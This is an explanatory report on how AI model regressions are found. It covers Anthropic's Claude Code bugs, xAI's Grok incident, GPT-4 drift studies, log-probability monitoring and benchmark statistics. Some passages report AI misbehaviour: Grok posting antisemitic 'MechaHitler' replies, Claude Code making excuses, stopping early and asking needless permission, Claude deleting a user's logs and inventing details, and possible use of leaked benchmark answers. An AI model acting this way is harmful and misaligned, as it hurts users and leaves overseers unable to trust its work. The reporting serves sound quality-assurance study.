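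The company's tests were of little help in 2025. It said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary even when nothing is wrong. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and turns half of those answers from right to wrong, a test with 1,000 questions loses only four correct answers. Isolated mistakes could also leave the scores unchanged. A programming agent that writes a syntax error may see the error message, correct the line and still pass the test, although a user would have waited longer. Engineers could not always examine the examples they needed, because privacy rules restricted their access to conversations, particularly those that users had not sent in as feedback.

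In 2026 many Anthropic employees were using a different version of Claude Code from customers, to try out new features. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

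The bug affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so testers who begin each trial with a fresh session would never see it. Anthropic called such sessions a "corner case", meaning a rare combination of conditions, but the programmer Simon Willison wrote the day after the report that he had 11 of them open, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones.

Anthropic's tests had shown the loss from the effort setting, one of the three problems of 2026, but the company misjudged how much its users would mind. InfoQ is therefore wrong to write that Anthropic's tests and internal use caught none of the three. A larger benchmark would have measured the loss more precisely, but not how much users would mind it. The length limit was more like OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because in both cases the tests before release came out well but did not cover what went wrong.

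### The remedies

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that would more reliably distinguish working from broken versions of its serving software. It also said it would test continuously on the systems customers use, where a routing error would show up, and build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

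These measures may have helped engineers confirm immediately in 2026 that the servers were working properly, though the company does not say so. They were less suited to the new faults. A continuous test of the servers would not reveal a bug in a program running on the customer's computer, especially one that appeared only after an hour's break.

Anthropic's April 2026 measures therefore dealt mainly with how it changes Claude Code. The company said that more employees would use the exact public version. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change and continue to test the effect of individual lines. For any change that could make the model less intelligent, it promised a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release. This last rule depends on someone recognising the risk beforehand, but deleting old reasoning was meant to make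 the program more efficient, and the 2025 change to token selection was meant to make it more accurate.

Anthropic also planned to improve its automated code review. It asked two of its models to review the faulty code, giving them the other code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is promising, but it comes from a single bug that engineers had already found, and the company did not report how many false alarms the newer model raises.

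The quality of this review matters more now that people write less of the code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and Anthropic says nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in mind. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

In both of its reports, Anthropic gives users much of the credit for finding the faults. In 2025, users' descriptions helped engineers separate the three bugs, and in 2026 the company thanked people who had posted specific examples it could reproduce.

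### Old instructions in Grok's prompt

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that an update the night before had unexpectedly added outdated instructions. The instructions affected how Grok interpreted posts on X, where it replies to users who mention it. The update was live for 16 hours before the company switched the chatbot off.

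xAI looked for the cause by removing instructions and observing the effect, much as Anthropic later did with Claude Code. Willison (2025) quotes the passage in which xAI identifies the three lines it held responsible. The first was an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The second was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and the third began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritise an engaging answer over its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Two of the three do not mention politics, and a tester who read them individually might well have approved them.

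In its full statement, copied at *groks instructies*, xAI says it normally tests the model first and then the complete chatbot, including its prompt. It does not explain why those tests failed to stop the update, but the instructions arrived through a change to other code, which a check of new models or of the intended prompt would not necessarily have covered. Afterwards xAI deleted the instructions, simulated the threads that had gone wrong and added more monitoring and checks before release.

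xAI also promised to publish the new prompt, as it had already promised to do two months earlier. In May 2025, someone had changed Grok's prompt without permission to make it give a particular answer on a political topic, according to the statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted at the time that the change had bypassed its review process. Outsiders can check a published prompt only if the chatbot receives the same text, and in July a software update had added instructions to Grok's prompt.

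The outdated instructions may not have been the whole cause. xAI called the failure independent of the underlying model, but on the day it published its explanation, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). An expert interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. The outdated lines were also not the only recent change, since according to PolitiFact, xAI had told Grok over the weekend before the failure not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

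These explanations can be partly compatible. If the hateful answers stopped when xAI removed three lines, the lines were necessary to produce them in that model. A model with different training might have followed the same lines without praising Hitler. But xAI published no results from its experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how often the answers appeared with and without each line. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that the company had released its prompts but little about its training data or methods.

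### What the companies' accounts leave out

These reports are valuable but hard to check, because only the developer has the full records of what its servers did. Anthropic's are unusually specific about dates, models and causes, but give much less detail about the size of the harm. The 2025 report gives the share of requests sent to the wrong servers but not how much worse the answers were, and it gives no comparable share for the corrupted output or the compiler bug. The 2026 report does not include how many sessions lost their reasoning.

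The accounts also depend on what a company counts as making a model worse. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes Anthropic's developer account as saying, "The models themselves didn't regress". This is true of the weights, but someone who used Claude Code at the lower default effort still got a worse assistant. Motives are even harder to establish. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning to save itself money and that the shorter wait was an excuse. The report mentions both waiting time and cost, but describes the cost as the user's. Shorter requests can save money for both sides, so the published facts do not show whether the commenter was right.

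A sincere first explanation can still be incomplete. While medium effort was still the default, Cherny replied to a critical analysis of Claude Code's logs by AMD's Stella Laurenzo. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that he said the setting she suspected only hid the model's reasoning from view, and that he advised people who wanted better results to raise the effort. His explanation did not include the bug that deleted reasoning. Anthropic's full report also does not mention a complaint from Reddit users that Claude Code passed work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected.

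One user also said that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn the length limit. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", not the limits of 25 and 100 words, so the user and Anthropic may both be correct. A programmer who can read the prompt can check such a claim, but outsiders can detect a fault inside the servers only from the model's answers.

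Most incident notices are also far shorter than these reports. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened one titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). In the first entry, OpenAI listed three affected parts of its API and said staff were investigating a potential issue. Customers could not tell from this whether the model was slow, returning errors or giving worse answers.

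## What outside monitoring and user complaints show

When a company discloses little about changes to its model, customers can test the model themselves. In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou released the first version of the best-known attempt, *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* They reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many enthusiasts had suspected for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the result seemed to confirm it.

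### A test made only of primes

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. Without doing any mathematics, a model could get full marks by always answering "yes" or no marks by always answering "no". When they tried 500 composite numbers (products of smaller whole numbers), the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

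Suppose a test uses 500 prime and 500 composite numbers, and one model version answers "prime" 97.6% of the time regardless of the number, while the next version does so 2.4% of the time.

| How often the model says "prime" | Correct on 500 primes | Correct on 500 composites | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 488 | 12 | 50% |
| 2.4% | 12 | 488 | 50% |

On primes alone the score collapses, but on both kinds together it stays at the level of a coin toss.

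Chen's team added 500 composites in a later version of the study and found a smaller fall in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June result fits the critics' explanation, because GPT-4 labelled 499 of the 500 composites as composite but also 488 of the 500 primes. It recognised only 12 primes, or 2.4%.

The March score of 84% is too high for a model that always guesses "prime". If the March version again recognised 488 primes, it must also have got 352 composites right, about 70%. However, many of the composites were easy to identify. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so that the last digit would not help. Chen's team drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%.

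The study's examples are consistent with GPT-4 having used the last digit, though this calculation does not prove that it did. The March version correctly classified 16450 and 9175 as not prime, but its output included the false claim that 4323 is not divisible by 3 (4323 = 3 × 1441). Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed that the model listed the possible factors of a number without dividing by them.

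### Which of the study's claims survive

The evidence shows that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but it does not support the claim that the model lost its mathematical ability. When asked to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about 4, just enough for a yes or no. Without that instruction, the two versions' scores were much closer, at 59.6% and 51.0%. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the June version skipped the steps.

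The later version of the study includes a second mathematical task that is harder to dismiss. GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range, so a bias towards "yes" or "no" could not produce a high score. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. On this task too, the June version left out the working and did much worse.

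| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions needing several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The two rows on code address Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about the extra text. Once the researchers removed it, the June version solved more of the 50 problems than the March version. On the search questions, formatting hurt the March version instead. In at least one case, it found the right answer but did not present it in the form the surrounding software required, and the software returned an error.

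The study also claims that GPT-4 became worse at following instructions, and some of the evidence depends on strict marking. When told to answer yes or no in square brackets, the model complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter. Other failures were more substantial. When told not to apologise or call itself an AI model, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.

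Random variation cannot explain changes this large. The researchers ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5, an older model. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% changed from the March version to the June version. The study is good evidence that an update can alter behaviour drastically.

### Detecting a change from one token

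OpenAI offered the March and June versions of GPT-4 under separate dates, so programmers could tell which one they were using. A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Repeating a benchmark every day might reveal such a change, but it is expensive. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. Programs send requests to a model through an API, and some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives a token, so a probability of 0.5 becomes about −0.69. These numbers can change even when the answer stays the same.

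The test has four steps:

1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the leading candidates.
2. Repeat the request several times, because the numbers vary slightly between identical requests. Collect a second set of replies later.
3. Average each token's log probability within each set, take the difference between the two averages without its sign, and average these differences over all the tokens.
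4. Mix the replies from both sets, divide them at random into two new groups and calculate the same difference. Repeat this many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one.

Suppose two tokens have average log probabilities of −0.70 and −1.60 in the first set and −0.75 and −1.50 in the second. The differences, 0.05 and 0.10, average 0.075. If only 8 of 1,000 random divisions give 0.075 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and the tester can conclude that the system has probably changed. Statisticians call the fourth step a permutation test. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the researchers give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.

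One letter is enough because most changes to a model alter nearly all its weights, which slightly shifts its probabilities even on unrelated prompts. To measure the method's sensitivity, the team made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They made some by fine-tuning (further training on a few conversations), some by removing weights and some by adding random noise. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example and the removal of about one weight in a thousand.

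The new method's main advantage is cost. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions and $146 for a method that compares the text of answers. Its gain in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain because the margins of error overlap. Given one test on an altered model and one on the original, the new method ranked the altered model as more different 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the algebra questions. All the methods did poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

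### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (particular models offered by particular providers) every hour for more than four months. At this frequency, an ordinary 5% significance test would give about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint. The team therefore compared each day's replies with the previous day's and reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

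They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. This is only partly because most of the endpoints served open-weight models. If the endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure are counted as closed models, the open ones changed about once a year and the closed ones about once every four years, though the rate for closed models is based on only three changes.

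No provider confirmed any of the 37 cases. The team wrote to four companies about the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The cases are strong signs of change, but there was no independent check on how many were real.

These alarms are not evidence that the models got worse, because the method cannot distinguish new weights from new serving software, or an improvement from a fault. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. A business that treated every alarm as a regression would devote much of its time to investigating harmless changes.

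The method also misses some harmful faults. If a routing error affects 0.8% of requests, as one of Anthropic's did at first, an hourly check will encounter it about once every five days. A check on the API cannot detect a fault in an assistant such as Claude Code that runs on top of it. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers in the study. Access can also become harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though its own API still allowed shorter outputs.

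### An audit of 6,852 coding sessions

User complaints cover systems that outsiders cannot monitor in this way, but they are harder to interpret. One of the most detailed came from Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chip company AMD. Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code's logs, posted on Anthropic's public GitHub page on 2 April 2026, covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls.

*La directrice de l'IA d'AMD critique vivement Claude Code d'Anthropic*, an article on the French site Developpez, summarises figures showing that Claude Code read 6.6 files for each edit in January and February, but only 2.0 in March. Rewrites of whole files rose from 4.9% to 11.1% of its changes. A script that looked for signs of excuses, early stopping and needless requests for permission found none before 8 March and 173 over the next 17 days.

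The increase in these phrases began four days after Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which makes a connection plausible. But the zero before 8 March is evidence that the phrases were absent only if the script was already running then. The number of files read is also an indirect measure, because an assistant that reads less before editing may be careless, or it may be working on code it has already seen in the same session. The most useful comparison would be whether the finished code worked.

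The earlier part of the record is also weak. benvanik (2026) writes in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a copy of the analysis posted online, that Claude produced the analysis from the poster's own data. The poster adds that Claude had deleted the January logs, which contained most of that month's work. The surviving logs begin on 30 January, so the claim that January was better depends largely on memory. Even thousands of sessions from one team cannot show how common a problem is among other users.

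Harder tasks could produce a similar pattern. A team that trusts its assistant may give it more difficult work, and a program becomes harder to edit as it grows. Laurenzo anticipated this objection. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her describing "a very consistent, high complexity work environment" and reports her claim that the same prompt reproduces the bad results. Running a fixed set of tasks on the old and new versions would have tested that claim more directly.

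The audit was partly right, though Cherny disputed its claim that a February change to how the model's reasoning was displayed was the cause. Anthropic later confirmed other faults, but the earliest began in March, so they cannot explain a decline in February.

After another user complained, Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, said he had read five of that user's transcripts. He reported that Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, even though the user had selected high effort. He suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to reason at each turn. This was not one of the three faults Anthropic later confirmed. Five transcripts are too few to establish a cause, but they gave engineers something specific to investigate.

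### Who complains, and about what

A study of Reddit posts shows how an update can upset users without making a model less capable. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from forums about ChatGPT and Replika, a companionship app. In each case, they compared the 30 days before and after a major update, when Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 and when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025.

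Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

The study measured what people wrote, not how well the chatbots answered. GPT-5 was reportedly colder than its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it to flatter less, so some users may have been complaining about a change the company considered a fix. Their distress could still be real, and an accuracy benchmark would not detect it.

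De Freitas noted that Reddit users choose to take part and may not represent the wider population. This self-selection can also change the figures from month to month. Suppose a forum normally has 1,000 posts a month, 200 of them negative. After an update, 194 unhappy users who rarely post add one complaint each to the usual 1,000 posts. Negative posts rise from 20% to 33%, even though no regular user has changed their mind.

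Users' opinions of a model can also get worse when the model has not changed. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that sceptics attributed the 2023 complaints to people noticing more of a chatbot's limits as they use it more. Chance may also contribute, because someone who adopts a chatbot after a run of unusually good answers will probably get more ordinary ones later (regression to the mean).

Complaints can still point to real faults. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that many developers thought Claude was ignoring instructions, taking unsuitable shortcuts and making more mistakes. Nine days later, Anthropic published the causes of several faults. The next day, Willison (2026) described the complaints as "grounded in real problems". By contrast, The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that when users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4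 "dumber" in 2023, the company denied making significant changes to models after release.

These cases do not show how often a wave of complaints points to a real fault, because nobody has counted the waves with no fault behind them. A complaint is more informative when it gives a date and an example that others can reproduce. Many similar reports from people who have not read each other's posts would be stronger evidence still, but it is hard to establish that the reports are independent once a complaint has spread widely.

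### Tests for a business that depends on a model

A business can reduce its exposure to changes by pinning a version, which means requesting a particular dated model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer one. The monitoring study offers some support for this, since it found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024. But pinning does not prevent changes to the serving software, and providers eventually withdraw old versions. In 2023, OpenAI kept them for only a few months.

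The business therefore also needs its own tests to run before and after switching versions. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose writing down what the model must do, grouping the tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocking an update if any group falls below its limit. Because each group has its own limit, a good average cannot make up for a failure that would stop the product from working. For a programming assistant, they suggest requiring more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, all structured output to follow the right format, and no security violations.

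Test conditions should match how the business uses the answers. A company that runs a model's code automatically should test the code exactly as delivered, but if its software first removes any extra text, the test should include that step.

The evidence for the full procedure is still limited. Chishti and colleagues tried it by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login functions remained fairly stable, while structured output varied more. One database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced update, but ordinary randomness could also explain the change, since repeated runs sometimes gave different results.

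The team chose its limits by intuition, and strict limits can cause false alarms. If a model formats 99% of its answers correctly, a test of 100 answers that allows no errors will fail about 63% of the time. The business can repeat the test before it blocks an update, or have its software catch badly formatted answers and request new ones.

Between full tests, a business can monitor everyday results. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends tracking a score tied to the task, such as how often people correct the model, and raising an alarm when the evidence of a change passes a set limit. For example, a company could add 1 to a running total for each failed answer and subtract 0.04 for each success, never letting the total fall below zero. At a normal failure rate of 2%, the total usually stays low. If the rate rises to 10%, the total grows by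 about 0.064 per answer and reaches an alarm limit of 5 after roughly 80 answers. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real fault.

When monitoring triggers an alert or an update fails its tests, the business can change its prompt, have people check the answers or switch to another model. It can return to the old version only while the provider still offers it, so it needs to start testing well before the withdrawal date.

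## How small a change a benchmark can detect

A company that tests a new model version before switching to it has to decide how large a drop in score should worry it. Suppose the old version answers 80% of 500 questions correctly and the new version answers 77%. The new version may be worse, or these 500 questions may happen to suit it less well than another 500 would.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to judge such results with ordinary statistics. The paper treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score then estimates how the model would do on the whole pool, and another sample would give a slightly different estimate. The standard error measures how much these estimates typically vary. For a score *p* on *n* questions it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so a score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of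 1.8 points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure, so the margin of error here is 3.5 points either way.

### Comparing two versions on the same questions

If the two versions had answered different questions, the sampling errors in both scores would affect the comparison. The standard error of the difference would be √(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.77 × 0.23/500), or 2.6 points, and the margin would be 5.1 points, well above the 3-point fall.

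Here, though, both versions answered the same questions. A question that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so an unlucky selection lowers both scores and largely cancels out in the difference. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the two versions' results on each question. Suppose the new version lost 8% of the questions (40 negative flips) and gained 5% (25 questions). *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance for this case, and the standard error becomes √((0.08 + 0.05 − 0.03²)/500), or 1.6 points.

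| Comparison | Questions | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 500 | 5.1 points |
| Paired | 500 | 3.1 points |
| Paired | 2,000 | 1.6 points |

Even with pairing, 500 questions are not quite enough to establish the fall. If there were 2,000 questions with the same proportions of losses and gains, there would be little doubt.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon recommend an exact form of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test ignores every question on which the versions agree. If the update made no difference on average, each of the 65 changed questions would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of at least 40 losses would then be about 4%, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be about 8%. Someone who had decided in advance to look only for a worsening would call the result significant at the usual 5% level,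 but someone looking for any change would not. With a result this close, it is more sensible to run more questions than to argue about the threshold.

An update may have made the model worse even if the fall in its score is within the margin. If the new version really is 3 points worse, a two-sided test with 500 questions and this many flips has only about a 46% chance of detecting the difference. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 970 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, under plausible assumptions about how closely the two models' results agree. A 1-point difference needs nine times as many, about 8,700. Anthropic's report of a 3% drop in one Claude Code evaluation is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tasks.

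Large test sets can detect much smaller losses. Kübler and colleagues ran 25,282 questions from six benchmarks on a Llama model and on a version of it that did some of its arithmetic at lower precision. The lower-precision version scored 0.79 points lower, and a loss that large would occur by chance less than twice in 100,000 trials. An unpaired comparison on the same questions would have missed the loss, because its margin of error is about 0.86 points.

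### Repeated answers and related questions

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, refined Miller's approach by measuring this answer noise separately from the noise due to the choice of questions. Testers can reduce answer noise by asking each question many times and averaging the results, but this doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

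On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison is significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that answer noise was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions in paired comparisons, so repetition is often worthwhile. All of Wang's data came from tests of correctness, and the pattern may differ for other qualities.

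Setting the temperature to 0 takes less computation than averaging repeated answers, but it moves the answer noise into the differences between questions, where such averaging cannot reduce it. For example, a model that gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time will then tend to get the first right and the second wrong every time. In Miller's example, this triples the variance that remains.

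The formulas so far also assume that the questions are unrelated. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark that generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from it and scored a small Qwen model on each set. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem in a set came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants from each of ten templates.

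The standard formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of problems from each source and ρ measures how similar their results are. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a factor of 7.7 for ten variants per template, so the 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The effect is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two software projects provided about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

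### Many benchmarks, many false alarms

Developers usually run many benchmarks on each update, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless update has a 95% chance of passing any one test but only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing 20 independent tests. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 64%. A developer who investigates the worst result each time will often find only random variation.

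The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.25%. This brings the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but it also raises the margin in the paired example with 500 questions from 3.1 to 4.9 points, so the developer will miss more real losses.

Another approach is to combine evidence across benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues found that pooling all the questions works best when an update slightly lowers performance on many benchmarks, while a test based on the largest drop works best when performance falls on only one. Google's May 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, lowered nine of eleven scores. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the probability of nine or more falls would have been about 3%.

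Some of this caution applies to Kübler and colleagues' own headline claim that their tests can confidently attribute even a 0.3-point drop to real degradation. That drop, in a larger Llama model, had p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076 on their three tests, and was one of 17 comparisons in the study. They also raise an alarm when any of the three tests does, which can produce a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. The 0.79-point drop is far more convincing.

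Published rankings have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reanalyses a public comparison of many models. After correction for multiple tests, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

### Whether a test measures what it claims to

Adding questions makes a score more precise but does not improve construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The prime-number test in the 2023 study of GPT-4 lacked construct validity, and using 50,000 primes instead of 500 would not have fixed that.

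*Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to examine how researchers establish the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. It warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading, and that weak links between tasks and the abilities they are meant to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected policy. It recommends better reporting standards and includes a checklist for benchmark designers.

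Validity is harder to calculate than a standard error, because nobody can observe "mathematical reasoning" directly and compare it with the score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two checks from the social sciences. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should tend to agree (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should be distinguishable (discriminant validity). A set of word problems might fail the second check if its scores tracked reading ability as closely as mathematical ability. A lower score after an update could then mean that the model had become worse at reading.

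### Faulty questions

Even a well-chosen task is useless if the marking is wrong. Three large audits in 2026 found many faulty items in respected benchmarks, but the percentages of faulty items they reported refer to different sets of problems.

| Benchmark | Set to which the percentage refers | Faulty items | Share of that set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model often failed | about 82 | 59.4% |
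| SWE-bench Pro, review by AI agents and a researcher | all 731 public tasks | 200 | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, review by engineers | all 731 public tasks | 249 | 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | all 350 original problems | 147 | 42% |

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a fault in real software and must fix it without seeing the tests used to grade its code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not. For instance, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the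 description left out.

The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362 problems, because o3 solved those consistently, so their tests must accept at least some solutions. If all 82 were impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, and their progress had slowed, so the benchmark may have caused some of the slowdown.

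OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after an audit of SWE-bench Pro, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher then reviewed these tasks, and a separate group of engineers reviewed them too. From the two reviews, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

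These faults do not always lower the score. The highest-scoring model passed 587 of the same 731 tasks (80.3%). The agents' review considered only 531 of the tasks sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. Some tests were so incomplete that an unfinished repair could pass.

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors too. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version the next month. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. The errors affected 128 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers and 19 of the 50 in the hardest tier.

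Faulty problems in a benchmark can distort a comparison between two versions of a model, even when both versions are tested on the same problems. Impossible problems make a real decline look smaller. If 16% of the problems are impossible, a 3-point fall on the rest lowers the overall score by only about 2.5 points. Faults can also make a harmless change look like a regression, for example if an update changes how the model names its functions and a strict test rejects the new names.

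### Ceilings and leaked answers

Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, the benchmark has little room to show further improvement. It can still show a decline, which is what regression evaluations are meant to detect, but some questions are so easy that a noticeably worse model would still get them right.

Kübler and colleagues looked for such questions in MMLU-Pro by running a Llama model ten times with some randomness. The model was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. They then compared the model with two altered versions, and found that removing these questions, nearly half the benchmark, still left 86% and 89% of the flips. The shorter test takes less computation, but it could miss an update that makes the model worse on questions it used to always get right.

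The usual formula also fails when a model answers every question correctly. A score of 20 out of 20 gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's ability were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. One of these, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 84% to 100% for a score of 20 out of 20. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

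High scores can also come from contamination, where a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified uses public code, so contamination is hard to avoid. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced the setting.

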